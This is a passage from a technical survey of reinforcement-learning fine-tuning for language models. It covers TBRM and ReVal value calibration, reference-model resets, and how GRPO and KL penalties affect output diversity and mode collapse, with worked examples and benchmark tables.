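
The equation should hold for every reply, whichever policy wrote it, so old replies remain valid training data and the kind of policy mismatch that makes a PPO critic outdated does not arise. However, the convergence proof by Yuan, Chen and colleagues assumes that the network can represent the optimal values and that the data sufficiently cover the text the policies under consideration would write. Without that coverage, extrapolation error remains possible.

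In the paper that introduced TBRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 45.4% across six mathematics benchmarks when trained with TBRM and 44.1% with GRPO, with both methods sampling four replies per problem. With one reply per problem, TBRM averaged 42.9% and PPO 41.9%, and TBRM used a third less memory than PPO because it had no critic.

### Calibrated initialization

Wang and colleagues object that TBRM can change a model even when there is nothing to learn. They define calibrated initialization as the property that, if the reward is always zero, the prior is the optimal policy under the training objective. Their method, ReVal, adds a correction to TBRM to give it this property.

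Suppose the raw logits after a prompt are 3, 2 and 1. Then V(s₁) = ln(e³ + e² + e¹), or about 3.41. At the start of training, π equals p, so their log-probabilities cancel. With zero reward, the model is already optimal, but TBRM's loss is 3.41², or about 11.6. Logits of 13, 12 and 11 give the same probabilities but a loss of about 180.

ReVal subtracts the reference model's own value for the prompt:

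( V(s₁) − V_ref(s₁) + ln π(reply) − ln p(reply) − r/β )²

Both values are 3.41 at the start, so the loss and its gradient are 0 for every possible reply. The model therefore does not change until it receives a reward.

ReVal makes the correction through reward shaping. At each token, it adds V_ref at the current state to the reward and subtracts V_ref at the next state. As before, these terms cancel along the reply, leaving only V_ref at the prompt.

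### Whether TBRM's optimum differs from the prior

Wang and colleagues claim that the prior p is not TBRM's optimal policy when the reward is zero. They reason that the loss pushes the log-probability ratio to cancel V(s₁) instead of returning the policy π to p. This cancellation can happen on a limited set of replies. If V(s₁) stays at 3.41, the loss on those replies is zero when each has e^−3.41, or about 3%, of its probability under the prior. The lost probability goes to replies outside the set.

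It can't happen on all replies at once. If the loss is zero for every possible reply, then

π(reply) = p(reply) · exp( −V(s₁) )

The probabilities of all replies add up to 1 under both π and p, so exp(−V(s₁)) must be 1, so V(s₁) = 0 and π = p. The prior is the only policy with zero loss, provided the network can lower its logits to the required level.

This agrees with the proof by Yuan, Chen and colleagues that the best policy under KL-control has zero TBRM loss. It also follows from Wang and colleagues' justification for ReVal's correction, which is that reward shaping doesn't change the optimal policy. If adding the correction doesn't change the optimal policy, TBRM must already have the same one as ReVal.

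TBRM can still move the policy away from the prior before reaching this optimum. For one-token replies with the logits above, zero loss requires each logit to equal the token's log-probability under the prior, so all three must fall by 3.41. If the logits can change independently, an update from a sampled reply lowers only the sampled token's logit, which shifts probability to the other two tokens.

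| Stage | Logits | Probabilities | KL from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0 |
| First token's logit has moved halfway | 1.30, 2, 1 | 0.27, 0.54, 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Zero loss for all tokens | −0.41, −1.41, −2.41 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0 |

The logits of common tokens fall first because the model samples them more often, so the policy temporarily gives too much probability to rare tokens. DBCQ may have had a similar problem because tokens missing from the recordings could keep values inherited from high initial logits. TBRM can correct this because it samples new replies from the current policy, so it eventually samples the overrated tokens and their logits fall too.

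In the appendix, Wang and colleagues train a model with TBRM and a reward fixed at zero. The KL divergence from the prior does not return to zero within about 600 steps. They say this confirms their claim, but the training path and limited sampling could produce the same result. The model writes long replies, and training samples only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. All its logits also share weights, so lowering them at the prompt can disturb probabilities elsewhere.

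Plotting V(s₁) alongside the divergence would help distinguish between the explanations. If V(s₁) were still far from zero, training would not have reached the optimum. An example small enough for the trainer to include every possible reply would test the claim about the optimum directly.

How much the starting error matters in practice depends on β. With β = 0.002, the reward term for a correct answer is 500, so an offset of 3.41 is less than 1% of it. For a wrong answer with a reward of 0, the offset is the entire initial error. A positive offset lowers the probability of that answer, which may help. The zero-reward experiment removes the reward term, so it shows the drift most clearly but gives little idea of how much the drift matters in ordinary training.

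### Other ways to remove the level

Lianfa Li's *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) modifies TBRM for a different reason, to reduce noise. The method samples several replies to each prompt and subtracts from each reply's error the average error of the others. V(s₁) is the same for all of them, so it cancels. This centered loss is zero at the start when there is no reward, as in ReVal. It makes up 80% to 99% of the total loss, and the ordinary TBRM loss makes up the rest.

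Li trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must make a target number from a few given ones. Ordinary TBRM solved 55% of puzzles in a single attempt, and the centered version solved 56% after 100 steps. By step 150, the centered version had fallen to 46%, although its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts had risen from 78% to 84%. Its loss was much steadier than ordinary TBRM's. But centering removes differences in difficulty between prompts as well as the arbitrary level, so the steadier loss can't be attributed to calibration alone.

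Wang and colleagues tried deleting V(s₁) from the loss and subtracting the average reward for each prompt. They argue that V(s₁) does not affect the optimal solution because it doesn't depend on the action. Training with this loss was stable at β = 0.2 but unstable at 0.02 and 0.002, while ReVal was stable at 0.02.

This may be because, without V(s₁), zero loss requires π(reply) = p(reply) · exp( r/β ), and these probabilities generally don't add up to 1. Suppose half the replies are correct, so that the rewards after subtraction are 0.5 and −0.5. With β = 0.02, correct replies would have to become e²⁵ times as likely, which is impossible. The loss therefore lacks a normalizing term of about 24.3. With β = 0.2, the missing term is only 1.8. In ReVal, V(s₁) − V_ref(s₁) can learn this term during training, so V(s₁) affects the solution and is worth keeping.

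### ReVal on mathematics benchmarks

ReVal also reuses old replies. In each round, it adds 1,024 new replies to a buffer that holds 5,120, then performs one update on the new replies and one on a sample from the buffer. The table shows average accuracy across seven benchmarks, six in mathematics plus the science questions in GPQA. The smaller model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the larger is Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

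| Model | Before training | GRPO | TBRM | ReVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 34.7 | 43.4 | 42.3 | 45.6 |
| 7B | 25.7 | 38.4 | 36.9 | 39.6 |

ReVal had the highest average for both models. Its lead over GRPO was largest on GPQA, at 4.5 points for the smaller model and 4.4 for the larger. GRPO did slightly better on AIME 2025 with the smaller model and on AIME 2024 with the larger one.

These results don't show how much calibrated initialization contributed, because ReVal and TBRM also differed in other ways. ReVal made two updates for each batch of new replies, and TBRM had no buffer. For the larger model, ReVal also used centered rewards and periodically replaced the reference model. Testing TBRM with only V_ref(s₁) added would have measured the effect of the calibration.

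TBRM did worse than GRPO here but better in the experiments by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, which used the same 7B model but different training problems, a different number of replies per problem and a different length limit. The ranking of these two methods evidently depends on such choices, and ReVal's 1.2-point lead over GRPO on the larger model may depend on them too.

Reusing replies did speed up learning in a simpler test. Wang and colleagues trained on one problem at a time and counted the rounds needed to reach a score of 95. When ReVal made up to eight updates per round, GRPO needed 3.6 times as many rounds as ReVal on a hard problem, 4.1 times as many on a medium one and 5.2 times as many on an easy one. When they trained the smaller model with only one reply per problem, ReVal reached its best performance in about 18% less time than GRPO.

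The buffer is only a mild test of off-policy learning, because no reply stays in it for more than five rounds and the old replies therefore come from recent versions of the same model. The chatbots of 2019 learned from conversations written by dozens of other models. TBRM's equation is valid in principle for data from other models, but these experiments don't show whether ReVal could learn from it.

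### Resetting the reference model

With the original prior as a fixed reference, the 7B model stopped improving after about 200 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a shrinking gradient, which is proportional to the error that the loss squares. As the policy makes correct answers more likely, ln π − ln p grows until it offsets r/β, so the error shrinks and the gradient shrinks with it. This should happen in KL-control as the policy approaches the best balance between reward and closeness to the prior.

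To continue training, they replaced the reference with a copy of the current policy. This resets the log-probability ratio and the difference between the two values to zero, so the reward produces a full gradient again. Resetting every 200 steps worked better than resetting every 50 or 400. With an interval of 400, the score rose noticeably around the time of the reset.

Each reset lets the policy move further from the original model. If training reached the exact optimum before each reset, the policy after k stages would be proportional to p · exp( k · r/β ), where p is the original prior. This is the optimum for a single stage with β divided by k, so three stages at β = 0.02 would be equivalent to one at about 0.007. Rawlik and colleagues' moving prior has the same effect.

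Setting a very small β from the start was less successful. Wang and colleagues compared values of 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002 on the 7B model. The policy stayed close to the reference at 0.2, but at 0.002 the divergence grew and training eventually collapsed. They plotted divergence from the latest reference, which they replaced every 200 steps, so the plot does not show the total distance from the original model.

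Yet they chose β = 0.002 for the 1.5B model, explaining that longer replies need a smaller β because the log-probability ratio adds up over all tokens. The 1.5B model wrote about 5,000 tokens per reply, so its reward term of 500 amounts to 0.1 per token. The 7B model wrote about 600 tokens per reply, and its usual β of 0.02 gives a reward term of 50, or 0.08 per token. With β = 0.002, its reward term would be 0.8 per token. The KL penalty's effect on each token therefore depends on reply length as well as β, so a β that is safe for one model can lead to collapse in another.

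## Output diversity as training moves away from the prior

DBCQ wrote nearly random text because it used unreliable value estimates to choose among the prior's samples. Most later work on language models reports the opposite problem, in which a model succeeds more often after reinforcement learning but keeps giving the same few answers. Turner and Einhorn (2023) suggested in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that the usual formula for advantages contributes to this, because it lets one kind of reward repeatedly push the policy in the same direction.

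### Limiting how far one reward can push

The usual one-step advantage, as in PPO with λ = 0, is r + γ · V(s′) − V(s). Turner and Einhorn's action-conditioned temporal-difference error (ACTDE) subtracts the value of the chosen action instead of the value of the state:

A(s, a) = r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a)

In their example, a model continues "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. Both words start at 50%, and all value estimates start at 0. After each try, the relevant estimate jumps to the latest reward, and the trainer adds the advantage to the chosen word's logit. If the model alternates between the words, the advantages are:

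| Try | Word | Usual advantage | ACTDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | party | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | wedding | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | party | −0.5 | 0 |

Under the usual formula, each further pair of tries widens the gap between the two logits by 1, so the probability of "wedding" approaches 100%. Under ACTDE, the logits stop changing once each Q matches its reward. They settle at 1 and 0.5, which gives "wedding" a probability of 62%.

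If the model starts from pretrained logits, ACTDE adds the rewards to them, so the final policy is proportional to p · exp(r). This is the KL-control optimum with c = 1, reached without a KL penalty. However, the total change in the logits depends on how the trainer initializes and updates Q. If each update moves the estimate only halfway to the reward, the advantages for "wedding" are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. These sum to 2, so its logit rises twice as much. If Q starts as a copy of the pretrained logits, as in the 2019 chatbots, the total change in the original example is the reward minus the logit, so the final logit equals the reward and no longer depends on the prior.

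Turner and Einhorn tested ACTDE on a tiny transformer with two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect", that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its architecture and Q-head loss resembled ILQL's. With PPO, the model immediately learned to alternate between the moves, which they list as the best strategy. With ACTDE, it kept mixing its moves, but results varied between trials and convergence was very slow. The policy may have been approaching the one the theory predicts, or one that picks both moves equally often. After a trial with different rewards, the researchers leaned towards the second explanation. A pretrained model that drifted towards equal probabilities would also lose its prior, though in a different way. They also wanted to compare the two methods on pretrained language models in a text adventure, but the models never learned to play it.

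One commenter on the post attributed the swings in the estimate to the learning rate. An estimate that jumps to each new reward swings between 0.5 and 1 forever, but the true advantage does not. The commenter also argued that collapse comes from poor exploration rather than from these swings. Turner replied that the swings did cause collapse in his example, and that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate.

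A calculation with exact values supports the reader's point about the swings. Suppose V always equals the policy's true average reward. At 50% each, V is 0.75, so the advantage is 0.25 for "wedding" and −0.25 for "party". The advantage of "wedding" stays positive until its probability reaches 100%, so the policy narrows without oscillating. More exploration would not prevent the narrowing either, because "wedding" earns more and, without a penalty, always writing it maximizes the expected reward. ACTDE keeps both words because it has a different end point.

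### How GRPO favors the common answer

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the comparison method in several experiments above, has no learned critic whose estimates could swing. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of replies, and a program or model scores them. Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, give the advantage of reply i as

A_i = ( r_i − mean reward of the group ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

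Every token in a reply gets the same advantage. If two of eight replies are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group.

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can check the answers. Results from GRPO and similar methods are evidence about how the policy moves away from the prior, but not about errors in value estimates, because these methods don't learn value estimates.

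d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe a feedback loop that can narrow a policy even when several answers earn the same reward. The policy samples its most common correct answer most often, so training reinforces that answer most often, which makes it more common still. As another correct answer becomes rare, it appears in fewer groups and its expected contribution to the update shrinks towards zero, so training can hardly bring it back.

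The loop is strong even in a very simple case. Suppose a policy has one adjustable logit for each of three answers. Correct answer A starts at 45%, correct answer B at 5% and a wrong answer at 50%. Following the exact gradient of the average reward, without clipping or a KL penalty, gives:

| Share of correct answers | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9 : 1 |
| 90% | 25 : 1 |
| 99% | 80 : 1 |

A and B always received the same reward. A language model's answers share weights, so its actual odds will change differently than they do here, but equal rewards don't guarantee stable odds.

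DBCQ's noisy selection made rare tokens more likely, whereas GRPO tends to make unsuitable ones rarer. An unsuitable token gains probability in GRPO only if the model samples it in a reply that scores above the group's average, and most replies containing such a token don't.

### Counting solutions

The most common measure in this work is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability P per attempt, it equals 1 − (1 − P)^k. Researchers usually draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate it as

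pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

Pass@k can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@64 is 99.9%. After training, the model always solves the first problem and never the second, so its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 50%.

Pass@k does not measure how varied the answers to one problem are. A model that always writes the same correct answer scores 100% at every k. D'Aliberti and colleagues therefore measure the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. If 90% of correct answers use one solution and 10% use another, this probability is 0.18. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem for which a program can check an answer and identify which solution it uses. In one, the model colors the points of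 a graph, and each valid coloring counts as a different solution.

D'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR methods on the five kinds of problem, and the measure fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning became more uniform in wording, logic and meaning after training with GRPO and DAPO.

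Leading commercial models also give few distinct solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colorings on average. Even 512 attempts per problem left many known solutions unused. Across seven such models, the probability that two correct answers differed averaged 0.232, compared with 0.570 for the most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters. D'Aliberti and colleagues had no versions of the commercial models from before reinforcement learning, so these figures don't show how much of the low diversity came from that training.

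### What a KL penalty preserves

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy over complete replies is

π*(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the KL-control optimum from the melody experiments, with β in place of c. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove it by rewriting the divergence of any policy π from π*:

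KL(π ‖ π*) = ln Z − (1/β) · ( average reward − β · KL(π ‖ p) )

Since ln Z does not depend on π, maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing this divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero at π = π*.

The formula also gives the odds of any two answers. Their prior odds are multiplied by the exponential of the difference in reward divided by β. With β = 0.02, a difference of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. For prior odds of 9 to 1:

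| Reward of the common answer | Reward of the rare answer | Odds under π* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 : 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1,336 : 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 : 16.5 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because π* gives a nonzero probability to every answer that is possible under the prior. These probabilities are indeed nonzero, but they can be too small to produce much variety in practice. The rare answer in the second row has a probability of 0.07%, so it would take over 900 samples to have an even chance of seeing it.

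GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that optimizing this objective correctly naturally reduces diversity. The table shows two ways this can happen. If rewards differ and β is small, the highest-reward answer gets nearly all the probability. If rewards are equal, π* keeps the prior's probability ratios between answers, so an answer that was rare before training stays rare relative to the others.

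But when answers are simply right or wrong, the objective can't explain why a solution that was common in the prior almost disappears. Suppose the prior uses two methods equally often, and one is correct 60% of the time and the other 50%. When β is small, the optimal policy π* removes almost all the wrong answers and uses the two methods in a ratio of 1.2 to 1. A model that uses only the first method has moved further from the prior than π*.

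Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to how training approximates the target distribution, not to the target itself. A language model cannot represent every distribution exactly, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this favors concentration on a few answers. A model can write the same correct answer every time by making one token likely at each position, but keeping all correct answers in their original proportions requires coordinated adjustments to its probabilities wherever those answers branch. When β is small, wrong answers are penalized heavily, and it is easier for the model to concentrate on a few answers that carry little risk of error.

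### Forward and reverse KL

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ p), is the reverse KL. It averages the log-ratio over text that the policy writes, so it registers a missing solution only indirectly. The forward KL, KL(p ‖ π), averages over text from the prior and grows sharply when the policy stops writing something that the prior often wrote. For a prior that divides its probability equally between two solutions:

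| Policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 99%, 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.9999%, 0.0001% | 0.69 | 6.21 |

In this example, the reverse KL can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, while the forward KL has no upper limit. At β = 0.02, the reverse KL penalty for dropping one of the solutions completely is equivalent to only 0.014 of reward.

Li and colleagues tested the difference on SQL database queries. They built a model that used five styles of solution, then sampled 32 answers to each question before and after training. The answers covered all five styles before training, but most were in a single style after GRPO with a reverse KL penalty. A forward KL penalty preserved considerably more of the styles.

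They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Bird, a set of SQL problems, and tested it on Bird, Spider (SQL problems for other databases) and mathematics. In the table, DAPO is a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ from their average. The mathematics column averages pass@8, pass@16 and pass@64 scores from different benchmarks.

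| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

All four trained models had lower pass@16 than the original model on both SQL benchmarks. Li and colleagues argue that reverse KL speeds up the loss of diversity, but on SQL it preserved more diversity than DAPO, which has no KL penalty. Reverse KL did worse than DAPO only in mathematics. Forward KL did no better than reverse KL on Bird, and its advantage appeared on problems unlike the training data.

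The direction of the KL may not be the only reason for that advantage. The researchers applied the reverse KL penalty to all training problems but the forward KL penalty only to problems that the original model nearly always solved. On those problems, the forward penalty in effect trained the model to imitate stored correct answers from the original model. Testing reverse KL on the same easy problems would help separate the effect of the KL's direction from the effect of the choice of problems.

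On Bird, the pass@16 of a larger model, OmniSQL-32B, rose from 79.8 to 81.9 with the Jensen–Shannon version but fell to 78.8 with GRPO. In mathematics, every method raised the average pass@k of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but lowered its pass@64 on AIME 2025, one of the hardest benchmarks. Training can therefore reduce a model's chance of solving some problems within k attempts while increasing it for others.

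Other results limit the case for forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than was useful. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a forward KL penalty also allows collapse when the difference in reward is large compared with β. Applying its formula for the optimum to two solutions that start at 50% each, with rewards 0.1 apart and β = 0.02, gives the worse solution about 9% of the probability under forward KL, compared with 0.7% under reverse KL. With a smaller β, the worse solution would almost disappear under forward KL too.

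### Between the two directions in theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues change the divergence between the policy and its target, rather than the penalty for moving away from the prior. Their target removes every wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions as the prior. If the only two correct proofs have probabilities of 9% and 1% under the prior, they have probabilities of 90% and 10% under the target. For right-or-wrong rewards, π* approaches this target as β goes to zero.

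They approximate the target using α-divergences, a family of measures that changes smoothly from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Raising α penalizes the policy less for missing correct proofs and more for writing wrong ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and tested it on 200 new problems with 256 attempts each.

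The model trained with GRPO and no KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the original model, but the original overtook it by pass@16. Training with α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of any method and still improved pass@1. With α near 1, the model was about as accurate on single attempts as the GRPO model and usually solved more problems over 256 attempts.

A strong reverse KL penalty also preserved coverage. GRPO with β = 0.1 improved on fewer problems than GRPO without a penalty, but it made only three previously solvable problems unsolvable within 256 attempts, the same number as α = 0.25. For one problem, GRPO without a penalty wrote the same proof all 16 times. A reverse KL penalty can evidently prevent much of this narrowing if β is large enough, though single-attempt accuracy is then somewhat lower.

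The researchers also tallied the earlier theorems that the proofs used. Models that used a wider range of theorems generally had higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. All these results come from one base model and one kind of task. Training with a low α was also unstable until the researchers capped its largest updates.

### A few decisive tokens

A model can lose a whole approach while most of its next-token probabilities stay nearly the same. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it by reinforcement learning, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe. At every position in answers written by each trained model, the team compared that model's next-token distribution with the base model's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The average divergence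 was highest near the beginning of an answer, where a model often chooses its approach.

Even at positions where the base and trained models differed, training mostly reordered plausible tokens. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of these cases with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL.

To find out how much these few positions matter, the team swapped tokens between the models. First, the base model generated the answer, with the trained model's tokens substituted wherever the two distributions differed by more than a threshold. Then the team reversed the models' roles. The table shows roughly how many tokens had to change to transfer or remove the gain on AIME 2024 problems.

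| Model writing the answer | Model supplying the swaps | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more swaps, so no single token was responsible. The base tokens that ruined the trained model's answers were mostly reasonable in context, but they seem to have sent the rest of the answer in a different direction.

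Swapping tokens works partly because of the experiment's design. If one model supplies the token wherever the two differ, the result must resemble that model's own writing. The small number of swaps needed is more informative. With SimpleRL, the gain of about 17 percentage points depended on roughly 30 to 40 tokens per answer.

The experiment measured accuracy, not the number of approaches, but it suggests why a model can lose much of its variety while the KL divergence stays small. Suppose one early token decides between two methods, and training changes their probabilities from 50% each to 99% and 1%. If nothing else changes, the reverse KL for the whole answer is 0.64, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 10,000. Averaged over 10,000 tokens, that is 0.00006 per token, even though the model now rarely uses one of the methods.

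### Training that keeps more solutions

Some newer methods change the reward so that rare correct answers gain more. GX-Chen and colleagues rescale rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to all good answers, and they report better diversity and performance with either direction of KL. By the formula for π*, if two correct answers have prior odds of 9 to 1, the rarer one needs an additional reward of β · ln 9 to become equally likely, which is only 0.044 at β = 0.02.

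*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome. A correct answer that appears 90% of the time then earns 1.11, and one that appears 10% of the time earns 10. Each reward multiplied by its answer's frequency is 1, so the common answer no longer gets more total reinforcement. The KL penalty is then needed only to keep the policy near the prior, not to prevent collapse.

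D'Aliberti and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and save the first example of each new kind of correct solution the policy finds to a training problem. Training then replays all the saved solutions equally often, even those the policy now rarely samples. They combined this replay with MaxRL, an existing training method, and tested it on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Averaged over the five kinds of problem, pass@8 was 90% higher than with Dr. GRPO, and the effective number of different solutions was 1.9 times as large.

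Some of that gain could come from extra training on correct answers, so the researchers tested a version that replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them. Equal replay preserved about 0.6 more solutions per graph problem than proportional replay, which supports their account of the feedback loop, but it was no more accurate overall.

When replay was compared with KL penalties of different strengths, stronger penalties preserved more variety but lowered pass@8. On average, replay achieved higher pass@8 at the same level of variety. The penalty did better on Python problems and a meal-planning task, because the original model already used many different solutions there. A KL penalty can preserve only the variety already in the prior, and replay can preserve only solutions that the model finds during training.

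Output diversity also depends on which problems the model trains on. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on problems grouped by how often it had already solved them. Training only on problems with no observed success raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems the model had already solved lowered it, and the decline was larger the more often the model had solved them. More training on these problems can hardly increase how many of them the model can solve in 256 attempts, but it still concentrates probability on the answers the model already gives most often.
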